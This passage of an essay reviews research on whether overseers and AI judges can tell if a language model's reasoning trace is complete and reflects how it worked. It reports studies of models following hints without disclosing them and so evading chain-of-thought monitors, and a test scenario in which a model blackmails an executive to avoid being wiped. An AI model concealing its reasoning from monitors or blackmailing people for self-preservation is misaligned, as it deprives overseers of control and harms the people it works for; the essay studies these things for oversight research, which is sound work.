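An explanation can also be phrased as a reason without giving one. In an experiment published in 1978 by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, someone asked to go ahead of people about to use a library's photocopier. With five pages to copy, 60% agreed when the person gave no reason, 93% when the person added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, and 94% when the person said they were in a rush. With twenty pages, 24% agreed whether the person gave the empty reason or none at all, compared with 42% when the person said they were in a rush. So people seem to attend more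 to the content of a reason when agreeing is more inconvenient, which is mildly encouraging for overseers with a lot at stake.

Researchers call such reasons placebic, after the placebo. In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested them in a prototype AI system that recommended food. One group saw real explanations, one saw placebic ones and one saw none. The placebic explanations produced levels of trust similar to the real ones, but with only 30 people across the three groups, the experiment could easily have missed a difference. The pens trace would contain a placebic reason if it said, "Ana pays 12 dollars because that is the price after her discount."

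Finally, a reader may accept an incomplete explanation because they want to stop. In 1996, Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster described how people with a strong need for cognitive closure, or a definite answer, tend to seize on the first answer that will do and then hold on to it. Time pressure, noise and tiredness strengthen this need, while having to justify a judgment weakens it. An overseer at the end of a long queue might accept the trace without the 16 dollars, even if it read badly and gave no reasons, because accepting it lets them move on.

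These influences need different tests because a rating of how well someone understood can't separate them. Rewriting a trace more clumsily should reduce the effect of fluency, replacing its reasons with empty ones shows whether readers need the content, and giving readers more time should reduce the need for closure.

### Can the feeling of understanding be trusted?

The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that scientists shouldn't take a sense of understanding as a sign that an explanation is good. He thought the feeling often comes from overconfidence and from hindsight bias, which makes an outcome seem to have been predictable once we know it. For instance, an overseer who knows that the correct answer is 12 dollars might feel that the written steps were bound to lead there.

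C. Thi Nguyen extended the argument in 2021. We can't investigate everything fully, so he argues that we use the feeling of clarity as a signal that we have thought about a question enough. Anything that produces this feeling without understanding will then make us stop thinking too soon. Nguyen was mainly worried about people who produce it deliberately, with conspiracy theories or misleadingly simple measurements, but a summary written to be readable could have the same effect even if nobody meant to mislead.

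Another philosopher, Stephen Grimm, argued in 2009 that the feeling can be a reliable guide for people whose background beliefs are accurate. This seems to be the best reply, since experts such as mathematicians often sense correctly that an argument works. However, it helps overseers with only one of their two questions. Their feeling that the answer follows may be somewhat reliable, because they know a good deal about prices and discounts. But they know far less about how the model computes its answers, which makes the feeling of seeing why it wrote 12 much less reliable.

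### The illusion in explanations of AI predictions

Chromik and colleagues adapted Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to test whether explanations of an AI system's predictions create this kind of illusion. Participants played private lenders on a website where an AI system predicted the risk that each borrower would miss a payment. A table showed 16 loan requests at a time. Red cells marked facts about the borrower that raised the predicted risk, and blue cells marked facts that lowered it. Participants could also view other requests and try invented ones.

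The shading explained one prediction at a time, but participants had to judge how well they understood the system as a whole. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after exploring the table, after writing an explanation of 50 to 100 words, after a test of predicting what the system would do, and after seeing their results. In one version, 40 people, mostly young adults from a university mailing list, took part with a moderator on video. In the other, 107 people took part online without one, and first rated their understanding after seeing the predictions with no shading.

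| When people rated their understanding | With a moderator | Online, no moderator |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On this scale, a 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the facts. Online participants already rated themselves above 4 before they saw any explanation. Writing an explanation reliably lowered ratings only in the moderated study, where people took about 11 minutes to do it. Online participants took under 7 minutes, and their ratings barely fell. Their ratings dropped by a full point after they saw their test scores, which averaged 2.66 out of 8, compared with the 1.86 expected from guessing.

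Almost anyone would lower their rating after learning they had failed a test, so the last row is weak evidence for an illusion about explanations in particular. There was also no group that gave repeated ratings without explaining anything, a comparison that Meyers and colleagues later showed to be important. Still, the test scores show that the online participants' initial confidence was largely unjustified. The comparison between the two versions suggests that having to explain something exposes poor understanding only if people put in the effort, though the two groups also differed in age and background.

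### Confidence after reading a trace

Three experiments come closer to the overseer's situation by showing people the written reasoning of language models. In the largest, reported in *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people in the US ten logical reasoning problems of the kind used in the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Everyone had to consult an AI chatbot on each problem before choosing an answer.

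One group saw only the chatbot's answer. Another saw the answer with a short summary of its reasoning. The last group watched the full trace appear and then pressed a button to reveal the answer. The first two groups used GPT-5, but the full-trace group used gpt-oss-20b, whose raw reasoning is visible. The researchers chose problems on which both models got 5 out of 10.

| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
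|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 43.9 | 45.6 | 45.2 |

The cleanest comparison is between the summary and the answer alone, because both used GPT-5. Summaries made people trust the AI and enjoy using it more, but did not improve their scores. This fits a pattern that Kim, Vaughan, Liao and colleagues (2025) describe in earlier research, where the presence of an explanation can raise trust whether or not the explanation deserves it.

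All three groups thought they had solved about eight problems, and their confidence in individual answers didn't differ reliably. The full-trace group overestimated its score the most, by 2.44 problems compared with 1.74 for people who saw only answers, because it solved fewer problems. That lower score could be due to the different model. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that long, fluent traces gave people an illusion of understanding, but seeing a trace didn't make people feel more successful. One could argue, though, that it kept them from noticing that they were doing worse.

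The evidence for fluency is also indirect. How much people enjoyed the chatbot predicted how far they overestimated their score, and trust did not reliably improve the prediction once the analysis included enjoyment. Fernandes and colleagues take this as consistent with fluency. But people rated their enjoyment after the task, so thinking they had done well may have made them like the chatbot more. A more direct test would vary how smoothly the reasoning reads while keeping its length and content the same, which this experiment didn't do.

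The experiment supports Trout's side most strongly by showing that people's confidence only weakly indicates whether they are right. When a problem that a participant got right is paired with one the same participant got wrong, their confidence was higher for the right one only 56 to 59% of the time on average, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. Traces and summaries didn't improve this. People who described themselves as better at monitoring their own thinking when they work with AI were, if anything, slightly more overconfident, so laboratories shouldn't choose overseers by asking them how carefully they think.

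Participants' accounts of how they used the model's output help explain the results. In the full-trace group, 35% mainly took the model's answers, and one said they had "just followed exactly what it suggested". Another 31% used the reasoning as a guide. Only 21% worked out their own answer first and then checked it against the model's, as a good reviewer would. In the summary group, 29% did this. Someone who takes the model's answer can be confident in it without having a view on whether the reasoning is complete.

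### One sentence of certainty

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, asked 68 people to check simple facts with an AI's help. Each person saw six answers with reasoning, and half of the reasoning contained a deliberate mistake. Participants accepted 94% of the answers with correct reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning.

The small difference may be less alarming than it looks. In the paper's example, the AI correctly answers that Miami isn't on the West Coast, but the flawed reasoning starts by placing Miami in California. A participant who knows where Miami is should accept the answer anyway, so the acceptance rate doesn't show how many people missed the mistake.

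People accepted 96% of the answers when the reasoning ended with a statement of certainty, such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question", 84% when it ended with a statement of doubt, and 91% when it ended with neither. The 12-point difference between certainty and doubt is larger than the 8-point difference between correct and flawed reasoning. These statements add no step to the argument, though a model's doubts could be a useful warning. Park and colleagues also found that confident wording made readers less likely to report a missing step.

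Sun and colleagues planted errors but didn't remove steps, so their results don't measure how complete people found the reasoning. In written comments, though, some participants said they had looked for omissions. One checked whether the AI had considered "certain things that I was thinking about", and another said the reasoning confirmed that the AI was "missing things". Some readers evidently look for gaps, at least when they already have their own idea of what the answer should include.

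### Long traces don't always feel complete

Only one of the three experiments, reported by Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, included direct questions to readers about gaps. The researchers were studying which kinds of trace are best for training small models, and whether people find those same traces easy to understand. They showed each of 100 people five questions about events in someone's life, with the facts needed to answer, the model's answer and its reasoning.

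Each group of 25 saw one kind of reasoning. The first saw raw traces from DeepSeek-R1. The second saw GPT-4o-mini's summaries of those traces, limited to 100 words. The third saw explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterward from the same traces. The fourth saw short traces that a program built by picking out the relevant facts. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that there were "no major gaps or missing reasoning steps", and later how frustrating they had found the task.

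| Kind of reasoning | Agreed there were no major gaps | Frustration |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | 3.33 | 4.58 |
| Summary of the trace | 4.54 | 2.04 |
| Explanation written afterward | 4.26 | 2.42 |
| Built by a program | 4.72 | 2.42 |

The paper calls these figures medians, but whole-number ratings can't have a median of 3.33, so they are probably averages. Either way, people rated GPT-4o-mini's summaries as more complete than the original traces. A summary normally has fewer steps than the original, so readers can't have been counting steps. They may have been responding to how easy the text was to follow. Or the summaries may have been more complete, since the questions were simple enough for a full argument to fit in 100 words, and a summarizer could have removed wrong turns that made the raw trace look disjointed. Nobody checked how many gaps each text had.

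These ratings are hard to reconcile with Fernandes and colleagues' results. Their participants found the task no more demanding with full traces than with summaries, and rated full traces slightly higher for matching the model's answer (81 out of 100, compared with 77). Only 10% described the traces as a burden, including one who called the responses "so incredibly long".

Several differences between the experiments could explain this. The traces came from different models. Rambling reasoning probably seems more out of place on a simple question about dates than on a hard logic problem. Most importantly, Bhambri and colleagues' participants had to evaluate the reasoning, while Fernandes and colleagues' participants had to solve a problem and could skim. Sessions with full traces took 51 minutes on average, compared with 59 for summaries, which suggests that few people read the long traces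 closely enough to find them demanding.

If that is right, readers may feel that an explanation is complete mainly when they read summaries and tidy traces. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) gives some further support. When a language model wrote explanations of technical charts about AI predictions, people's ratings of their own understanding rose by 0.35 points on a 5-point scale and their trust rose by 0.26. Most users of commercial models see summaries, so they would be the most likely to mistake an incomplete explanation for a complete one. Staff and outside evaluators who read raw traces would be less likely to make that mistake, especially with the compressed traces that Astra writes.

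That doesn't mean they would be better at finding gaps. Someone who gets lost in a rambling trace may call it incomplete even though it contains every step. If readers judge completeness by tidiness, they will rate that trace too low and a tidy trace with a missing step too high. They could easily make the second mistake with the traces that Emmons and colleagues altered, which often stayed just as legible after losing an important step.

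## Whether the story a reader sees is how the model worked

Readers who find a trace complete can then make another mistake by believing that the model reached its answer the way the trace describes. The complete pens trace is a sound argument for 12 dollars, but most readers will also take it to show that the model wrote 12 because it had already written 16.

Researchers disagree about how far to believe such accounts. In Quanta Magazine's 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck says that "the model is reasoning like a human would" and that anyone can check this by looking at the chain of thought behind a proof the company had published. According to the essay, however, OpenAI had released a summary rather than the trace itself, and two experts had rewritten that summary with the help of another model, so anyone who looked would have read a tidied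 version. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati compares traces to mumbling to jog your memory, where the words barely matter.

### Deleting a sentence to see what changes

Testing whether readers can tell which parts of a trace a model used requires first finding out which parts it used. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) chose a target sentence in a trace, deleted one earlier sentence, and had the model generate the target sentence again with the rest of the preceding text unchanged. If the new sentence differed in meaning from the target, they concluded that the target depended on the deleted sentence. The model always chose its most probable next token, so random variation couldn't produce a difference. An AI judge rated how similar the two sentences were, and the researchers used only the clear cases.

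In one example, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out his weekly total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The participant sees the six sentences before it and has to pick the one of these four whose deletion would have changed it:

- A remarks that James is doing sprints.
- B restates the problem, including the 60 meters.
- C announces that the model will break the problem down.
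- D says, "First, let's understand the components here."

The model can still read the 60-meter distance in the problem when B is removed, though B looks like the obvious choice because it is the only option that mentions that distance. Participants also got a hint, the start of the model's new sentence, "So first, maybe I should find". That seems to fit D better, since a model that hasn't yet written "First" might well do so now.

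Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 such questions, with bonuses for the best scores. The traces came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B working on 15 grade-school math problems. Participants were right 29.0% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. They got 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen3's, which is worse than guessing. Participants with a technical background did no better than the rest, nor did those who used AI more often, and taking longer over a question didn't help.

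On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence. That choice was right on 10 of the 25 (40%). The abstract of the latest version gives 42%, but 42% of 25 is 10.5 questions, so the 40% in the body of the paper is probably correct.

In one of the questions that most participants got wrong, a man buys 16 glasses at 5 dollars each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. The model calculates a total of 64 dollars and then writes "Wait, is that right?" This check depended on the first words of the trace, "Okay, let's see". Without those words, the model skipped the check and began to state its conclusion. Most participants thought the check depended on the sentence that calculates the discounted price of 3 dollars. They probably could not have worked out the right answer from what the words mean.

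### Problems with the deletion test

Some participants understood the argument but were still marked wrong. In another problem, Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which has 20, and the target sentence multiplies 4 by 20. Most participants picked the sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many. The multiplication does rely on that fact, but the trace repeats it just before the target, so deleting the sentence they picked made no difference, and the test counted their answer as wrong.

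Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, use a measure that is less easily distorted by repetition. They slightly change the numbers in one step, but not the earlier ones, to test whether the model's answer depends on that step. They also change the numbers in all the earlier steps and test whether the original step still makes the model favor its answer. A step's score is the average size of the two effects on the model's confidence, so a repeated fact can still raise its score through the second test.

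Even on this measure, many steps have very little effect. On a standard set of math problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored half a percentage point or less, as did over 30% of those written by Kimi-K2.6, a much larger model. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from another large model's traces, that model kept most of its accuracy. Repetition therefore can't be the only reason that steps seem to have little effect, although an altered number may also fail to change a capable model's answer because the model can redo the calculation from the problem.

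A second objection is that deleting a sentence leaves a text the model would probably never have written. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that artificial edits can give misleading results. The researchers inserted sentences expressing, for example, doubt or ethical concern into a model's trace in scenarios where it could blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Sentences they wrote or took from other traces hardly changed what the model did, but sentences the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases stopped the blackmail entirely. These were insertions, so we can't infer from them how much deletion distorted the results of Levy and colleagues, or in which direction.

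Always taking the most probable token is also a problem. Suppose the model was 51% likely to write "Wait, is that right?" and 49% likely to write its conclusion. Almost any change to the earlier text could then reverse the choice, and the test would treat "Okay, let's see" as crucial even though it had shifted the probabilities only slightly. Generating the next sentence many times, with and without the deleted words, would show how much they mattered.

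The test also left out the connections that readers are probably best at seeing. It never included the sentence immediately before the target as an option, because a model that loses its last sentence tends to write it again. But most of the inferences that come easily to readers are between neighboring sentences.

The models solved all of these problems correctly, and the problems were easy enough that the exact wording of the trace may not have mattered much. Levy and colleagues chose them so that participants could concentrate on how the sentences were connected. They expect the same result in other subjects, but nobody has repeated the test on problems that are hard for the models.

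### Gap-filling, or not knowing how models use text?

Low accuracy alone doesn't show that the participants filled in missing reasoning. They could see every sentence up to the target, and nobody asked them to say what was missing. They had to predict what a model would do after an edit, which most people have no experience of doing. Someone who had never thought about how the model worked could do as badly as someone with a detailed but mistaken theory.

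But readers agreed too often to have been choosing at random. The score on Qwen3's traces also suggests that they shared a rule that led them to the wrong sentence, though with only about 25 questions per model, a few unusual ones could account for the score. In the sheep and glasses problems, the popular choice was a sentence that a person could plausibly have relied on when writing the target. If that was the rule, readers were connecting the two sentences with a "because" that was correct for the argument but didn't match how the model produced the target.

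*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that these two kinds of connection differ. Pairs of researchers independently marked how the steps in 31 traces related to each other, for example which step was a premise for which. They agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. An AI system then labeled many more traces in the same way. Lee and colleagues compared these labels with a causal measure, which hides one step from the model and records how much the model's predictions for a later step change. The causal measure was not much better at finding the labeled connections than assuming that each step was connected to the nearest steps.

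Trained readers can therefore agree on an argument's structure without learning how the model used it. The causal measure is imperfect, and Lee and colleagues suggest that distance between steps adds a lot of noise to it. Still, agreement between two overseers is poor evidence that they understand the model.

We can't tell from Levy and colleagues' study whether participants thought they had found the answer in the text. "Cannot tell from the text" would have been a reasonable response to many of the questions, but it wasn't an option. Participants in the studies by Xuan and colleagues could give that answer, and they still tended to read things into the explanation that it didn't show. The deletion experiment gives fairly good evidence that ordinary readers can't recover the model's process from its words, but much weaker evidence that they believe they can.

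### Finding the steps that mattered

Another way to measure a step's importance avoids artificial edits altogether. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, stop a trace just before a step, let the model finish it 50 times, and count how often it reaches the answer it originally gave. They do the same just after the step. The difference between the two rates is called the step's advantage:

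advantage = chance of the original answer after the step − chance before it

They call a step consequential if they can be confident that it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points.

In one geometry problem, the model writes "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and goes back to check, which has no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer. Later, it writes "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", and the chance rises from about 52% to about 94% because the model has found a wrong sign. An overseer could easily give the two remarks equal weight.

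Du and colleagues then asked whether AI judges could find the consequential steps by reading the trace. The main test used math solutions by a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with its extended reasoning mode turned off. Only about 2% of the steps were consequential. Larger judges did better than smaller ones, but the best reached only about a ninth of the highest score that random variation in the measurements allowed on familiar sets of problems.

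Training the judges on examples helped much more when the final answer was wrong. The table shows how many of the steps that the stronger trained judges ranked in their top 0.5% were actually consequential, on new problems from sets the judges had trained on.

| | Wrong final answer | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Picking steps at random | about 2% | about 2% |
| Trained judges | 55–60% | 8–16% |
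| Best achievable with these measurements | 61–62% | 72% |

The good results for wrong answers may be partly due to a shortcut, because the consequential step in those traces was often the one that stated the final answer, which is easy to spot. For right answers, the largest trained judge did little better than the smallest, which suggests that the text doesn't contain much of the needed information. That would make it hard for overseers to learn from a trace how a model got something right. However, nobody gave the task to people, and the traces came from a much weaker model than those whose traces overseers usually read.

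A step can be necessary even if it has no advantage. If a good model solves the pens problem every time, its chance of answering 12 dollars is the same before and after it writes "Four packs cost 16 dollars", because it would almost certainly have written something equivalent anyway. Du and colleagues acknowledge this, and say their measure is most informative for problems near the limit of a model's abilities. They found fewer traces with consequential steps on easy problem sets, including the one Levy and colleagues used.

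### Notes on a whiteboard

These experiments show that readers and judges often misidentify what mattered, but they don't explain why a trace can help a model without describing what it did. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation by comparing the model to someone who has to solve a problem on a whiteboard but whose memory resets every 10 seconds. In each interval, this person can read the board and add one word. They would write down whatever they needed to carry on, such as partial results, perhaps in abbreviations only they understood. They could also do several sums in their head and write down only the last result. Someone who read the board afterward could easily misunderstand how this person had solved the problem.

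Each new token a model writes depends only on the text so far. In computing, the information a process needs in order to continue is called its state. Unlike a log, a state doesn't have to record what the process has done. On this view, the chain of thought is the model's state, and overseers go wrong when they read it as a log.

The paper illustrates this with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. You get each number after the first by multiplying pairs of earlier ones and adding the results. For 42, the sum is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. A program that reads the numbers so far and writes the next one needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to produce 42, but those five numbers don't show the multiplying and adding.

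Levy and colleagues use the example to describe two misconceptions. The misconception of completeness is the belief that the written steps are all the steps. A different program could calculate two Catalan numbers at a time and write down only the second, producing the trace 1, 5, 42. A reader might invent another rule to connect those numbers and never suspect that half the sequence was missing.

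The misconception of shared meaning is the belief that the words mean the same to the model as they do to us. A third program could add 10 to every number it writes, producing 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and subtract 10 whenever it reads one back. It would work just as well, but anyone who took the numbers at face value would misread all of them. Similarly, "I need to reconsider this approach" might have a function in the model's computation other than signaling a change of mind.

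An overseer who knows that a trace may be incomplete can look for what is missing. But if the words don't mean what they seem to mean, careful reading won't help, and an overseer who correctly fills a gap in the English may still learn nothing about the model.

The programs only show that such a mismatch is possible. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* reports one in models trained on traces that researchers had swapped between unrelated problems. These models still solved 82% of problems like those in their training, but never wrote a valid trace. But when the training traces were valid, correct answers and valid traces nearly always occurred together on familiar problems.

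Levy and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that models trained on large amounts of human writing tend to use words in roughly the ordinary way, because a private code would go against that training. Some of the evidence from Lee and colleagues supports this. When reasoning models commented favorably on an earlier step in math and science problems, the step was correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 66.2% when they expressed uncertainty and 45.6% when they were negative. The comments were therefore related to correctness, but an overseer who trusted every favorable one would be wrong more than a fifth of the time.

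### Can a trace be useful without being the whole story?

Defenders of monitoring can accept most of this. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, argues that safety work may need only enough information to catch a problem, not a trace that records every cognitive step. METR treats the trace as a tool the model uses for memory and planning. This is close to the whiteboard view, but METR draws the more hopeful conclusion that you can learn a lot about what someone is doing from their notes. If a model writes out a plan to copy itself to another server, an overseer doesn't need to know which sentence caused which to see the problem.

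This works only if models write down the revealing parts of their reasoning. Korbak and colleagues argue that on hard enough tasks, models have to write some of it down. Within a single token, information passes through a fixed number of layers in one direction. For a longer chain of reasoning, in which each step needs the result of the last, the model has to write out intermediate results and read them back. The pens problem may be short enough to solve without writing anything, but planning a long cyberattack probably isn't.

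The best evidence for this comes from hints that are difficult to use. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues found that Gemini models often followed a simple hint without disclosing it, but seldom did so when using the hint took substantial work. Models could follow the hint that a professor favors 12 dollars and not mention it, because they could copy the answer without any scratch work.

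Anthropic reported that models were less likely to disclose hints on harder questions. The two findings are compatible, although they look like opposites, because a hint can be easy to use even when the question is hard. A hard question may even give the model more reason to copy the hinted answer, which takes no written reasoning. The defenders' argument therefore applies when the misconduct itself is hard, but it gives little reassurance about easy misconduct on hard tasks, such as following a biased suggestion while judging a complicated medical case.

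The argument also doesn't guarantee that the text contains the right parts of the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a trace could contain only harmless-looking steps while the incriminating ones stay hidden. The written steps can be unsound even when the problem is hard. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, models trained on valid traces more often paired right answers with invalid traces as problems became harder than those in their training. And what counts as hard depends on the model, so a stronger one may be able to do more of the reasoning without writing it down.

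The blackmail scenario that Macar and colleagues studied shows how much a trace can help and where it can mislead. A model working as an email assistant learns that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. Traces that end in blackmail sometimes include sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The obvious reading is that the model blackmailed the executive because it wanted to survive.

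Macar and colleagues tested this by replacing sentences about self-preservation with other text the model generated, repeating the process until the idea stayed out of the rest of the trace. This usually took only a few attempts. Removing the idea hardly changed what the models did next, so the sentences that best explain the blackmail to a reader seem to have done little to cause it. Sentences that laid out a plan, such as emailing the executive about the affair, had more influence. The researchers don't claim to have ruled out self-preservation as a motive, since it could still affect a model's actions without appearing in the trace.

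An overseer would have been right to stop the model, whichever sentence alarmed them. But a developer who tried to prevent another case by training the model not to talk about its survival might find that it still sent the email.

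## Whether AI judges notice missing steps

An overseer who can't tell from a trace how the model worked can still check whether the written argument is complete. AI models do most of the first reading, so people may never see the gaps those models miss. A tool that marked gaps for human readers would also need an AI that can find them.

### The same traces, read by AI

Park and colleagues gave six AI models the moral-reasoning traces from their human experiment and asked whether each contained an error. Three were commercial models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and three were small open ones with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Individual models caught 30 to 68% of omissions, 70 to 94% of contradictions and 50 to 88% of fabrications.

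The researchers then put the question to a judge in three different ways:

| What the judge had to do | Sound traces flagged | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Fabrications caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for a factual or logical error, as people did | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Look for any of three errors, with definitions | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Also check for a missing premise | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

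Defining the errors made the judge much better at telling incomplete traces from sound ones. On these figures, its d′ for omissions rose from about 0.35 to 1.65. It then fell to 1.28 with the last version, so telling the judge to look for missing premises mostly made it more likely to flag any trace. With the general question, people did better than this judge on omissions, with a d′ of about 0.75, and about the same on contradictions.

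The 79% may be too high. When Park and colleagues made the flawed traces, they had an AI judge confirm each omission and replaced any it couldn't confirm, which would have removed some of the omissions that were hardest to detect. They also point out a circularity, since the judge does well only if the person using it already suspects omissions.

Asking the judge again doesn't solve the problem. In a separate test with five attempts per trace, the judge caught omissions in 28.4% of attempts. If its misses had been random, it would have caught about 81% of the omissions at least once in five attempts. It caught 42%, so it was mostly missing the same omissions each time.

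### Deleting steps from correct solutions

In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike used 450 solutions to competition math problems in which people had marked every step as correct and useful. They removed 10 to 70% of the steps in the middle of each solution, or one to six steps from a solution of the median length of 13. Three AI judges scored the shortened solutions from 0 to 4 on Emmons and colleagues' coverage scale.

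| Middle steps removed | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 | 3.47 |
| 30% | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 | 3.06 |
| 50% | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 | 2.44 |
| 70% | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 | 2.17 |

A score of 3 (most steps present) is generous for a solution missing nearly half its steps. But the judges weren't always lenient. When Mittal and Arike asked them to find a faulty step in a complete solution, they reported an error in 40 to 55% of the solutions that had none.

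The reference scores also came from GPT-4.1, but with access to the original solution and a list of the removed steps. With that help, it scored solutions missing 70% of their middle steps 0.78 points lower than it did without it. The model seems to have needed to see what was missing, like the shoppers who notice a camera's missing features when they have a fuller description to compare. But the list may also have led it to penalize solutions for missing trivial steps, and no person scored them to check which score was fairer. The judges also never scored the intact solutions, so we don't know how much the first deletion lowered their scores. Mittal and Arike add that they used only one prompt for each task, so better instructions might help.

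### Gaps a judge may be right to pass

*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) reports the highest miss rates. Madiraju deleted a required calculation from worked solutions to grade-school math problems, then asked four AI judges whether the answer followed. The judges passed 78 to 99% of the incomplete solutions and flagged at most 3.3% of the intact ones.

Madiraju acknowledges that passing these solutions is defensible, because the question was whether the answer follows, not whether the solution shows every step. Passing the pens trace without the 16 dollars is defensible for the same reason. A pass is misleading only if an overseer takes it to mean that nothing is missing.

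The judges were also very small, with between 2 and 26 billion parameters. One of them answered "valid" for 148 of 150 solutions, so it barely distinguished between them. The largest flagged only 4.7% of the solutions with a deleted step, but 29.3% of those to which Madiraju had added an invented fact. It could evidently flag some kinds of error, though a test with plain arithmetic errors would have shown this more clearly.

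Madiraju also shows models accepting a fact that nobody has established, much as an overseer might accept Ana's membership. When asked for a total in dollars "given that Jones was born in Ohio", a model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When asked for the same total given that Jones sells each item for 3 dollars, it worked out 42 dollars without mentioning that the price wasn't in the problem. The model could simply have been cooperating with the user, who is entitled to suppose a price. But in a similar test, models sometimes wrote that a passage stated the invented fact when only the question did, which is much closer to gap-filling.

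*LogicGraph* (2026) describes a "gap-filling bias" in AI judges. In its example, a solution concludes that a system is controlled because it is operational and has dispensers, but never cites the rule that connects these facts. AI judges accept the step, while a program that checks formal logic rejects it. As with people, their acceptance doesn't show whether they supplied the missing rule or never noticed that the step needed one.

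### Turning an absence into a question

Doctors use AI scribes to draft clinical notes from consultations, and a second AI, called a judge, can check the note against the transcript. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested judges on notes that each had one known error and a correct version for comparison. In 293 notes a fact from the consultation was missing, and in 202 a fact was added or altered.

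The researchers tried eight versions of the judge, varying its instructions, the form of its answer and how many times they asked. When a note had an added or altered fact, these judges scored it below its correct version in 79 to 94% of cases, counting ties as half. When a note had an omission, they did so in 50 to 63% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. An automated search for better prompts didn't produce a usable detector under the same conditions.

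Fox and colleagues think that "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to look at. They got better results by breaking the task up:

1. One model lists the medically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. A second check removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades how important each remaining one is.
3. A judge looks for each fact in the note and says whether it is there.
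4. The system flags the note if a critical fact is absent.

This caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. The best of the original eight caught 8.3% and wrongly flagged 6.5%, so d′ rose from about 0.1 to 1.2. A single prompt that told the model to list the facts first and gave it room to reason caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Its d′ is also about 1.2, so it probably caught more because it flagged notes more readily.

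About a third of the improvement came from the list, and most came from making the judge answer separately for each fact instead of giving the whole note one score. Both methods nearly always failed when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note, and the first caught none of 57 such cases. Similarly, if a trace mentions "the 16 dollars" without calculating it, a judge that only looks for the number could miss the skipped step.

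The false-alarm rates also rose to 22% and 44% on real notes from commercial scribes, though some of those notes may have had unconfirmed omissions.

### Making the judge write out the step

The clinical judges could check the transcript to see what the note should contain. A judge reading a trace has no such record and has to work out the missing steps itself. Yifeng Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tests for gaps by having the judge write out a detailed version of a step. If the judge can't, the step may have a gap.

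The judge first splits the proof into small steps and marks each one "open". For each step, it writes a fuller derivation that reaches the same conclusion by the same route. It must list separately what it took from the proof, what it took from outside and what is trivial, and give a proof or a precise source for anything from outside. If the derivation works, the judge marks the step "verified". It can mark a step "flawed" only if it identifies a specific error, and it must then check that the error is real. It accepts the proof only if every step is verified, and rejects it if it confirms a flaw or stops making progress.

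In the pens example, the judge would write that four packs at 4 dollars cost 16 dollars, take the price from the problem and verify the step. If the problem didn't mention Ana's membership, the judge would find no source for it and leave the step unverified. The judge fills gaps on purpose but records its additions separately from the original text, so a person can see what the trace left out.

Sun tried this on 21 research-level proofs, averaging the results over three runs. Codex 5.4 is the model that also powers the step-by-step method.

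| Method | Valid proofs accepted, of 11 | Invalid proofs rejected, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 reads the whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex 5.4 reads the whole proof | 7.3 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4 judges one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
| Codex 5.4 writes out each step | 8 | 10 |

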